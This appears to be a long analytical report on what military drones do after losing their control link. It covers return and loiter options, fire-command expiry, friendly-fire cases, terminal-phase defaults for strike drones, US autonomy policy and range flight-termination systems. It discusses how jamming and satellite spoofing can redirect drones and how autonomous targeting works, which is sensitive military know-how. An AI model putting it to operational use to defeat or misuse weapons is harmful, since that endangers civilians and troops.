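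Circling uses fuel that the drone needs for the trip home. If it has fuel for six hours, is two and a half hours from base and must land with half an hour in reserve, it can circle for three hours at most. A headwind that adds half an hour to the journey reduces that to two and a half hours. The computer has to keep updating this limit, because the drone can no longer return once the limit has passed.

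After that, the drone follows its stored route and lands, ditches or otherwise comes down where planners have judged it acceptable. The US Department of Defense allows for a preconfigured response in which the vehicle crashes in a safe zone. It also gives the example of a drone whose engine fails and which tries to glide to a planned recovery point. A drone with no stored return point may keep flying until it is out of range.

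| Option | Navigation | Route or area | Recognition by friends | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle in place | Must work, or the drone drifts | This patch of sky must stay clear | Needed within reach of friendly batteries | The fuel runs out, or the enemy who jammed the link finds the drone still there |
| Return to base | Must work all the way | The whole route must be clear | Needed, above all near the base | Friendly defences shoot it down, or it brings live weapons to a crowded airfield |
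| Go to another recovery point | Must work, usually for a shorter trip | The point must still be empty and in friendly hands | Needed along the way and by the recovery crew | Troops, civilians or the enemy have moved in |
| Land or ditch at once | Matters little, if the planners know what is below | The ground or water below must be clear | Not needed in the air | It hits somebody, or the enemy collects it |
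| Fly straight on | None needed to hold a heading | Everything ahead must be clear | Needed wherever it ends up | It crosses a border or comes down at random |

The best choice changes during a flight. Over enemy territory, circling is usually a poor choice if jamming cut the link, because the jammer is probably still there. Returning home is then more attractive, provided the last part of the route doesn't pass over batteries whose crews aren't expecting the drone.

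### Which order stands when contact returns

The US Department of Defense's 2021 guide gives the example of a drone that is set to return to base if it loses its link, and loses it just after receiving a command to fire. If contact returns, the Department wants the drone and its weapons to "default to the planned or expected state". That could mean returning to base, as planned for a lost link, or firing, as the operator last commanded.

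Other parts of the guide support returning after a lost link. Authorisations to attack a target should expire after a time that suits the mission. The latest policy, rules of engagement and operator decisions take precedence over older ones. A weapon should not select targets that a person has not already selected while communications are unexpectedly down.

Together, these provisions suggest that the return should still go ahead, but that an old fire command should lapse and the operator should look at the target again before reissuing it. An operator who still wants the shot can order it again in seconds, but nobody can undo a shot at friendly soldiers who moved in during the outage.

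Giving each fire command an expiry time is better than cancelling it whenever the link is interrupted, which would make a drone defending a patrol useless under light jamming. If the authorisation lasts 20 seconds, a two-second interruption changes nothing, but a three-minute one cancels the attack. The drawback is that the drone might fire during those 20 seconds while the operator cannot stop it.

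Expiry times can also leave a fire command active after the operator has cancelled it. The Department suggests limiting how many undelivered messages stay valid, and for how long. Suppose the drone receives a fire command, the link drops a second later, and the operator sends a cancellation ten seconds after that. If undelivered messages expire after one minute and the link returns after three, the drone never receives the cancellation but may still be holding the fire command. Programmes therefore need fire commands to expire quickly and cancellations to stay valid until the drone acknowledges them.

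The operator also needs a fresh report of the drone's position, fuel and weapons before ordering anything else. The picture on the screen may date from before the outage, and a drone that has spent an hour flying home may not have enough fuel to resume its mission.

### Drones that did not turn round

A stored return plan can fail if the software that carries it out is faulty. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from its Patuxent River base in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the helicopter should have returned to base by itself, but it headed north-west instead. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", restricted further flights and modified the software.

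According to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, the helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) at 2,000 feet roughly toward Washington and entered the outer ring of the restricted zone around the capital, about 40 miles from the city. After about 20 minutes, operators regained control by switching to another ground control station and landed it safely.

Commanders were meanwhile discussing what to do if that failed. According to DefenceTalk, an admiral told reporters that they could let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it came down in a field, or shoot it down, which they wanted to avoid over a populated area. Fighters were close to taking off, but he said the military was "not close" to shooting.

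A year earlier, the US Air Force had faced the same choice over emptier ground. On 13 September 2009, its operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission, and the drone stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace. US Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) says that a crewed US aircraft brought it down in a remote part of the north, where it hit a mountainside. There were no reports of civilian injuries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds that an F-15E fired a missile at the drone as it flew towards the border with Tajikistan.

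The Air Force could choose where to end the Reaper's flight because a fighter reached it while it was still over mountains. Shooting down the helicopter near Washington might have killed people who were in no immediate danger from it. Shooting down a stray drone is therefore a reasonable last resort only if it can be done before the drone reaches a place where the wreckage could do serious harm.

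Drones that lose their link do not always return. In April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed after its operators lost contact with it, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). The Air Force's Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board attributed the loss of another Predator, on 4 September 2017, to a lost link that operators could not re-establish, for reasons the board could not determine. Searchers had not found the wreckage by the time the board finished.

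These cases can't show how often a return default fails, because investigators write accident reports about drones that crash, while a drone that loses its link and lands normally may be recorded only in a maintenance log.

### The Tornado that met a Patriot

A vehicle that flies home correctly can still look like an attacker. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, and shot it down, killing both crew members.

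The battery sent the jet an IFF challenge and received no reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit display may not have shown it. The ground crew had tested the encrypted part of the system before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission.

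The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of challenge that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. This arrangement probably made the codes harder to obtain. It also left the crew without the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly even though it did not answer their challenge.

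The Patriot's computer classified the track partly by its flight path. The criteria had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began the descent that any jet must make to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Once the symbol appeared, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board judged that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Delay is dangerous if the missile is real, because it is heading for the battery's own radar. But in this case, waiting for even part of that minute might have given the crew new information.

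*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew fired "in perceived self-defense" and within its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but it also listed the rules among the causes, because they were not robust enough to stop the crew from engaging a friendly aircraft in self-defence. If a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies, the remedy has to include changing the rules. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

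The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, counts this as one of two similar incidents involving coalition air defences within months. In the other, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Tornado's crew knew they were flying home and could use a radio. The coalition also had procedures for aircraft without a working IFF, but the crew could have used them only if they had known about the fault. A drone that has lost its link is worse off because its operator can't see a fault warning or change its route. A single power failure might disable both the link and the IFF.

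But the drone has nobody on board, so under the expected-loss rule the loss from hitting a friendly one comes mostly from debris and any live weapons that fall with it. If that loss averages 0.05 deaths and an attacker that gets through would kill ten people, the threshold for firing is about a 0.5% chance that the track is hostile. A battery with good reason to think the track carries no crew should therefore shoot if it seriously doubts that the track is friendly. The danger is that battery crews who get used to shooting at silent tracks will eventually shoot at a jet with people on board.

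Air defences under drone attack have less time to make such distinctions. On the night of 1 March 2026 (US Eastern time), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirms the loss. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service still listed all three as friendly-fire losses in September.

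"Air defences" here may mean a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* identifies one as the likely source of the fire. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* says that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after a drone killed six US soldiers at a port. Investigators were checking whether the jets' identification equipment worked and whether Kuwait knew their planned routes. CENTCOM did not say the jets were returning to base, so the incident is evidence about how allies recognise each other's aircraft, not about return routes specifically.

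### When the drone has the wrong position

Every option that takes a drone to a chosen place depends on navigation, which for many drones means satellite signals. An enemy can jam these signals by drowning them out, or spoof them by sending false ones. A receiver can detect that it has lost its signals, but if it accepts a false signal, it reports a wrong position that looks valid.

A drone flying home on a stored route needs to know its position just as much as a one-way drone flying to a target. In spring 2026, one-way Ukrainian drones headed for targets in Russia strayed into Finland and the Baltic states. Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had thrown four drones off course. All four carried explosives, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter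 its airspace*, but nobody was hurt.

A drone that holds its heading without knowing its position drifts sideways in wind without detecting it. A crosswind of 30 km/h pushes it 8 km off its line in 16 minutes. Mint's *Finland Warns Drone Activity to Continue After Airspace Breaches* (2026) quotes Finland's air force commander as saying that more than a hundred drones were detected near the country one weekend in March, and that some came within 8 km of the border. Other drones from the same attacks hit a power-plant chimney in Estonia and crashed in Latvia and Lithuania.

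Neighbouring governments had to choose between letting the drones fall and shooting them down. Finland didn't shoot at the first two, which fell in sparsely populated areas. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot one down over southern Estonia, which *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes as NATO's first interception of a foreign drone in Baltic airspace since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A French jet shot down another over Latvia three weeks later, according to *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026). By then the handling of stray drones had helped cause the collapse of Latvia's government.

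Drones were still straying on 1 September, when one entered south-eastern Estonia and another flew towards the city of Narva but turned back before the border. Estonia activated its ground defences and Turkish jets took off, but they did not fire (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). Holding fire worked well that night, since neither drone crashed or did any damage in Estonia.

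Fornusek reports in *NATO jet downs suspected stray Ukrainian drone over Estonia* that Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of deliberately redirecting drones into NATO territory. The Finnish investigators found jamming, which can push a drone off course without anyone choosing where it goes. Deliberate redirection is so far only an accusation, and would probably require false signals.

Spoofing is especially dangerous for a drone that returns to base by default, because the enemy knows roughly what it will try to do. If false signals place the drone 40 km west of its true position, it will arrive 40 km east of its base, which could be in a neighbouring country or on ground the enemy holds. An enemy who first jams the command link can also choose when the return begins. Iran claims to have captured a US RQ-170 drone in 2011 by misdirecting it in this way.

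A programme can have the drone check its satellite position against a source that does not rely on satellites, and return only if the two agree. If they disagree, the drone may need to come down early, because its position becomes more uncertain over time, making it harder to establish with reasonable confidence what is below. The National Land Survey of Finland says that interference with satellite positioning has increased significantly since 2022 and that there are few ways to stop it, and recommends work on alternative ways of finding a position.

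### Making the way home safer

A return corridor is a route that planners reserve for friendly aircraft and try to keep away from defended areas. The British board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered the location of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. Estonia has asked Ukraine for something similar. Its defence minister wants attack routes "as far from the NATO territory as possible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026).

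A corridor that avoids every battery may be too long for a drone that is low on fuel. A wide corridor allows for drift but gives an enemy more room to fly in with the returning drones. An enemy who watches several returns can learn where even a narrow corridor runs. Opening the corridor only when a drone is due makes it less useful to an attacker.

Operators can update the return point while the link works, for example when a battery moves or a base comes under attack. After the link fails, the drone will use the last point it received, so people on the ground have to plan around it. If it lost contact at 14:00 with four hours of fuel, they should assume it may still be flying until 18:00, unless somebody has seen it come down. Any battery that moves under the route before then needs to be told that the drone may pass overhead.

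After losing the link to a drone, the control station can still tell air-defence headquarters which drone is coming, by which route, at what height and roughly when. During the Fire Scout incident, officials told the Federal Aviation Administration that the stray helicopter belonged to the Navy, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. An announcement of the Fire Scout's planned route would have been less reliable, because the helicopter wasn't following it.

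The announcement also has to reach the missile crew, and the isolated Patriot battery in Kuwait lacked that information. It cannot be the only proof of identity, because an enemy drone could arrive at the expected time. A working IFF reply is better evidence. After the Tornado inquiry, the commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

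A drone could pass the same check before leaving friendly airspace. If its IFF fails later, while the link still works, the operator can send it to a recovery point out of range of friendly air defense batteries instead of back to base. The point should also be away from people, since the drone may still be carrying live weapons when it lands. The US Department of Defense asks designers to consider who and what is at the recovery site, to prevent parts of the vehicle from moving during recovery, and to let the crew see whether the weapons are safe.

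## Strike drones jammed in the terminal phase

A one-way strike drone has a built-in warhead and no base to return to. Its operator watches live video, picks a target and steers the drone towards it. The link between operator and drone often fails in the terminal phase, which runs from committing to a target until impact. Suppose the video breaks up when the drone is eight seconds from a military truck. The operator can no longer steer, cancel the attack or see whether anyone has walked up to the truck. What the drone does next depends on instructions set before the link failed.

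Many drones have no such instructions. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, most uncrewed systems that lose their link become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". The link can also fail without jamming when the drone drops below the operator's horizon. Over flat ground, an operator 30 km away with an antenna near the ground loses line of sight to a drone once it descends below about 70 metres. A diving drone may therefore be out of contact for its last few seconds even in an ordinary attack, so its default behaviour matters in routine use as well as in emergencies.

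### Five possible defaults

| Default | Target | Bystanders | Friendly troops | Whoever finds the wreck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the chosen target | Probably hit, if the drone can still find it | In danger if they arrived after the operator last looked | Get the strike they expected, but are in danger if they have reached the target | Usually finds fragments, unless the warhead failed |
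| Break off and seek the link | Escapes for now, and may have noticed the drone | Safer if the operator gets another look | Go without the strike for now | Finds a live warhead if the link never returns |
| Loiter near the target | Escapes, or the drone attacks later | In more danger if the drone attacks later without a new look | Have an armed drone overhead that they may not recognise | Finds a live warhead near the target |
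| Go to a disposal area | Escapes | Safe near the target, but in danger if the area isn't empty | Go without the strike, and may be under the drone's route | May be a clearance team that knows where to look |
| Disarm and crash | Escapes | Could still be hit by the falling drone | Go without the strike | Finds explosive and can't tell whether it is safe |

Continuing is the only default that completes the attack the operator ordered. Every other default spares the target, at least for now, but leaves a drone full of explosive that has to come down somewhere. Some designers might have the drone destroy itself to keep the enemy from studying it, but that also requires empty ground.

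The drone may not be physically able to break off. If its computer waits five seconds before treating the link as lost, the drone has three left to pull out of the dive. A drone that can't manage this will hit the ground somewhere near the truck. As with a bomb that a crew aborts too late, moving the point of impact helps only if the surroundings are emptier than the target. A shorter wait would leave more time to climb away, but the drone would abandon attacks over half-second interruptions.

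An enemy will also learn what the drones do by default when jammed. If they break off whenever they lose contact, a jammer on each truck protects the truck. If they disarm and fall, the enemy can roughly control where they fall by choosing where to jam, and could pick a village. In June 2026, US Senator Gallego asked the Department of Defense how it was balancing rapid adoption with preventing manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm" (Gallego, 2026). Continuing to the target gives the enemy less to exploit, because cutting the link no longer changes where the drone goes, but it also means the drone's own operator cannot stop it once the link is cut.

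### Chosen targets and new ones

The truck may drive off, or the drone may lose it in smoke. How US policy classifies the drone depends on whether it is allowed to look for another truck. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still guide itself onto the target at the end. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

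A drone that carries on to the truck its operator selected after losing its link is therefore semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, puts "fire and forget" missiles in the same category. A drone that searches for a different truck is autonomous, even if it does so only when jammed. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its special senior review only if they have no intended autonomous mode. The lost-link setting can therefore determine whether three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development and again before fielding. Some other weapons, mainly defensive ones, are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

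It makes sense to treat a jammed drone that continues towards its chosen truck differently from one that searches for another. Somebody looked at the first truck, judged it a lawful target and saw what was next to it. After the link fails, that judgement is a few seconds old but still applies to the same truck. Nobody has assessed the second truck, which could be an ambulance. Searching also puts far more people at risk, because the drone could strike anywhere it can reach on its remaining battery.

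The distinction is less clear in practice. A drone that loses the truck behind smoke and resumes its attack on a bus has changed targets, although its designers never meant it to. Because the Department's definition depends on what a weapon is intended to do, this would count as a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon. The Department accepts some risk of this kind. It also classes homing munitions that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics to maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

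An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search the area for single tanks, they may attack some that were never in the formation, and it is unclear whether the commander's original decision applies to those tanks.

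### Terminate or ask

The 2012 edition of the directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from engaging targets after losing communications unless an operator had selected those targets beforehand. The 2023 edition has no such clause, so programmes have to reach the same result through the definitions and the review. The Department's 2021 guide still advises against new targets after the link is unexpectedly lost, but it isn't binding.

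The 2023 edition keeps the directive's rule about finishing an engagement in the intended time, and also applies it to the intended area and other limits. A weapon that can't comply must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A jammed drone can't obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement once this rule applies.

A lost link does not trigger the rule by itself. If the operator meant to hit the truck within ten seconds and the drone can still do so, it may continue because the engagement is within its limits. The Department of Defense lists jamming among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". The Department also leaves open what a drone should do when it terminates an engagement. It could climb away, fly to a disposal area or crash on the spot, with very different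 results for the people below.

Official descriptions can make the policy sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. This is true of the jammed drone only if choosing the truck before the link failed counts as being in the loop. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service explains that the human judgement the policy requires does not mean manual control.

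### How quickly an authorisation ages

The advice that authorisations to attack should expire comes from precept DSP-14 of the 2021 guide. How long they should last depends mostly on how quickly the scene changes. Suppose nobody was near the truck when the operator last saw it, and that bystanders arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second. The probability that at least one has arrived after $t$ seconds is

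$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The rates below are illustrative. A rate of 0.02 per second means one arrival every 50 seconds on average, and 0.001 means one about every 17 minutes.

| Time since the operator last saw the truck | Chance of an arrival at 0.001 per second | Chance of an arrival at 0.02 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1% | 15% |
| 60 seconds | 6% | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 70% | Over 99% |

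On the busier road, there is a 15% chance that somebody will be there when a drone finishes its eight-second run. If the drone breaks off, circles for a minute and then attacks on the old authorisation, the chance is 70%. Unless the drone needs a new authorisation before it attacks, loitering is much more dangerous for bystanders than finishing the run, although it looks more cautious.

The same formula gives an expiry time. If a commander will accept a probability $p$ that somebody has arrived, the authorisation should last no longer than

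$$T = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

For $p = 0.2$, the expiry time is 11 seconds on the busier road and almost four minutes on the quieter one. Either is long enough for the drone to finish its run. A single expiry time for every mission would be too long for a town or needlessly short for a desert. The 20-minute-old report of the tank formation would be out of date on both roads.

The age of the information has to be measured from the operator's last good picture. If the video froze 20 seconds before the command link failed, the information is 28 seconds old at the end of an eight-second run, and the chance of an arrival on the busier road is 43%. The drone may not detect that the operator's picture froze, since its own camera was working normally.

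The formula is only a rough guide. People also leave, so the chance that somebody is still there is lower than the chance that somebody came. On the other hand, people don't arrive at a steady rate around an attack. An earlier explosion may bring rescuers to the truck, raising the rate just as more drones are on their way.

A 15% chance that someone arrives doesn't rule out continuing, because breaking off may be worse. Suppose that any arrival would be one person, who would be killed. Continuing then means 0.15 expected bystander deaths. If breaking off late would drop the drone among houses, with a one-in-five chance of killing one person, the expected deaths rise to 0.2. If the truck is in an empty field, breaking off poses almost no risk to bystanders, and the decision depends on how badly friendly troops need the truck destroyed. The attacker's legal duty to suspend an attack is little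 help during those eight seconds, because nobody can see whether the scene has changed.

### Practice in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack alone. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that getting one small attack drone to its target may take three to six people. When jamming cuts the link, their work is wasted. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine in Ukraine. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres.

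At 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the operator loses contact at the start of that run, there is a 30% chance that a person or vehicle will arrive on the busier road before impact, twice the chance over eight seconds. Onboard guidance that works from farther out gets the drone past longer-range jammers, but it also lengthens the time between authorisation and impact. If the link holds while the drone steers itself, the operator can still watch the final 500 metres and may be able to call off the strike.

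Most of the better-documented systems attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but according to Just Security, operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then adjust its path without a radio signal, and could identify and prioritise targets. Under the US definitions, the drones would probably still be semi-autonomous, because a row of bombers on one airfield is a specific group and the definitions allow a weapon to prioritise within it.

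Russia's V2U may be a fully autonomous strike drone. Just Security writes that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and that it can reportedly select and attack targets without any contact with an operator. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, so it is unclear how much the V2U does by itself. Ukrainian intelligence may well be right about captured examples, but what a drone's software can do is weaker evidence than a record of what the drone did in an attack.

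Such records are hard to get. Analysts disagree about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones chose their own targets in Libya. A 2021 UN report described the drones attacking without a data connection, but the manufacturer disputes that they were autonomous. From the ground, a drone finishing an attack on a truck its operator chose looks the same as one that found the truck itself.

Neither CSIS nor Mother Jones measures how many drones jamming brings down, or how often onboard guidance leads to a hit. Any claimed hit rate needs a clear denominator, such as all drones launched or only those that reach the terminal phase. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 fail on the way and 32 of the remaining 40 hit. The manufacturer could correctly advertise an 80% hit rate for its terminal guidance, even though the unit's commander saw only 32% of the launched drones hit. The 80% figure leaves out any drones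 that jamming stopped earlier in the flight.

Hits are also hard to count. Operators usually learn the result from the drone's own video, which ends when the enemy jams the link. Unless a second drone is watching, the unit has to guess what happened in the cases where terminal guidance matters most. A trustworthy figure would come from independent observers who recorded the result of every launch and compared drones with and without the guidance against similar targets under similar jamming.

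### Fibre-optic control

Some drones avoid the problem by unwinding a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming doesn't affect the link, and the operator keeps control even when the drone is below the horizon or behind a hill. If a bystander appears two seconds before impact, the operator sees them and may still be able to steer the drone away. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use such drones.

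The drone can fly only as far as its fibre reaches, and a longer spool is heavier, which leaves less capacity for battery or explosive. The fibre can snag on trees or wreckage, and may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. The strand on the ground may also lead the enemy to the operator. Fibre therefore suits attacks a few kilometres beyond the front much better than attacks hundreds of kilometres away.

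Fibres also break, sometimes in the last few seconds, so a fibre-controlled drone still needs a default for when it loses its link. Its designers have the same choices as before.

The Department of Defense directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided and wire-guided ones. Its terminate-or-ask rule therefore probably doesn't apply to a drone that an operator guides over a fibre. The directive probably would apply if the designers added onboard guidance in case the fibre breaks, because the operator would no longer guide the drone manually all the way.

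### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on a Washington Post story, found that the government had still not published a new version in late September. None seems to have become public by early December either. The defence committees in Congress may see a new version first, because the Pentagon has to notify them of any change within 30 days.

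The memorandum offers reasons both to end and to continue a jammed drone's attack. The White House wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either with a drone that has lost its link, which is a reason to end the attack. But the memorandum also calls for ensuring that no adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend. If a drone breaks off whenever it is jammed, the enemy can disable it by jamming. This second passage is mostly about contracts and suppliers, so it probably shouldn't be read as an order to keep attacking. Letting the drone finish a short run at a chosen target, under an authorisation that soon expires, would respect both aims fairly well.

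*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would require ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control. Jamming takes away manual control, so the bill would need to specify what a weapon should do when that control can't be restored. The bill would also require records of how a system selected its targets. A one-way drone usually destroys its memory on impact and can't transmit while jammed, so the record may end too early to show whether the drone kept to its target or switched to another. According to Liang, the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

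An international rule is further off. 谭 reports that in September US and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several provisions from a UN text on autonomous weapons, including one on human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. In November governments gave themselves two more years to develop proposals. Mother Jones notes that these could turn out to be optional.

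## Flight termination and range safety in testing

On a test range, a missile or drone usually has a safe state, which is wreckage on unoccupied ground. Staff clear that ground before the flight, know which aircraft and ships are nearby, and face no enemy trying to make the flight fail. Test vehicles therefore often carry a flight termination system, independent equipment that ends a flight before it can endanger people. But a programme may remove or disable that equipment before the weapon is used in combat, so a fault that would end a test flight may not end a combat flight.

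### Empty ground and time to wait

Wreckage on an empty range comes close to being harmless, reachable and stable all at once, and no single state in combat does. It lands where there are no people, the range can bring the vehicle down at almost any point in its flight, and the pieces stay put until a disposal team arrives. Ending a test also does far less harm than holding fire in a battle, because the programme loses an expensive vehicle and some data but no attack gets through.

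The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) covers tests of missiles and artillery as well as space launches. The council, a body of US military and NASA ranges, wants every range to try to contain all hazards within the area it controls, whether the flight goes well or badly. If a test's hazards cannot be contained, the range commander may authorise it with a small, calculated risk to people outside. The criteria are advisory, and a commander can accept a higher risk with a documented waiver if the mission is important enough.

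A range can also wait until the area is clear, which a battery under attack cannot do when an airliner appears. The range keeps uninvolved aircraft out of any airspace where the chance of a hit by dangerous debris exceeds one in a million, and it does not launch if it knows an aircraft is inside. It warns ships away from areas where the chance exceeds one in 100,000, and if a fishing boat strays in, it can delay the launch by an hour.

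### How a termination system works

Before the flight, the range's safety staff work out where debris could fall and draw limits inside the boundary. During the flight, they track the vehicle and keep predicting where it would land if its flight ended then. If that point nears a limit, a range safety officer sends a command to the termination equipment, which might shut down the engine, open a parachute or break the vehicle up.

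The limits must allow for delay, much as a combat abort must. If a missile covers 1.2 km before flight termination takes effect, and the pieces can travel another 2 km, the limit must lie at least 3.2 km inside the boundary. A limit much farther in would destroy working missiles that had strayed only slightly.

An onboard computer can replace the officer by comparing the vehicle's position with stored limits. This eliminates the radio link and the officer's reaction time, but if the computer has the wrong position, it could destroy a healthy vehicle or let a stray one continue.

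A flight termination system must still work when the rest of the vehicle has failed. The usual requirement is a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning engineers must be 95% confident that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Showing this by testing complete systems alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and each test might destroy the equipment. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) instead combines analysis with tests of individual parts, such as batteries and receivers, and checks of the whole system before launch. Each programme tailors the requirements with the range, and the tailored version becomes enforceable under the contract. For commercial launches, the FAA also recognises a "reduced reliability" class of flight safety system, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

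### When the range's own signal is lost

An officer's command normally travels by radio, so the officer can lose contact with the termination system too. A fail-safe termination system automatically ends the flight if it loses the range's signal for longer than a set time. Needlessly destroying a healthy missile this way would count as a "safe" failure under the IEC definition, which is a fair description on a range.

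A fail-safe system destroys a missile that loses the range's signal, even if the missile is healthy. Suppose the signal drops out on one flight in 50, and the missile leaves its corridor on one flight in 50. The system would destroy about 2% of healthy missiles. Without it, only one flight in 2,500 would produce a stray missile that the range could not stop, if the two failures were unrelated. But they probably are related, because a tumbling missile may turn its antennas away from the range's transmitter. The missile could then lose the signal just when the range needed to send the destruct command, which is a good reason to accept the loss of some healthy missiles.

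The Range Commanders Council also provides for systems that let the range switch the fail-safe function on or off by command. Switching it off makes sense once the vehicle can no longer reach anybody. In combat, leaving it on would let an enemy destroy every missile within range of a jammer.

### The casualty estimate

For each mission, the Range Commanders Council limits the risk to the general public to 0.0001 expected casualties in total and a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty for any individual. A casualty is a serious injury or death. The limits for people essential to the test are higher, at 0.0003 in total and one in 100,000 each. Keese and Barton's *Risk Assessment and Its Application to Flight Safety Analysis* describes one in a million as the long-standing maximum individual risk for non-participants in hazardous tests at Sandia National Laboratories.

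A simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

$$E_C = P \times A \times D \times f$$

$P$ is the probability that the missile leaves its corridor, and $f$ is the probability that the termination system fails when needed. $A$ is the area in which the falling missile would injure or kill anyone present, and $D$ is the number of people per square kilometre. Without a termination system, $f$ is 1.

Suppose $P$ is 0.02, $A$ is 500 square metres (0.0005 km²) and $D$ is 50. Without termination, the expected casualties are 0.02 × 0.0005 × 50 = 0.0005. A termination system that fails once in 1,000 demands reduces this to 0.0000005.

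| Case | Expected casualties | Compared with the limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| No termination system | 0.0005 | Five times the limit |
| A system that fails once in 1,000 demands | 0.0000005 | 1/200 of the limit |
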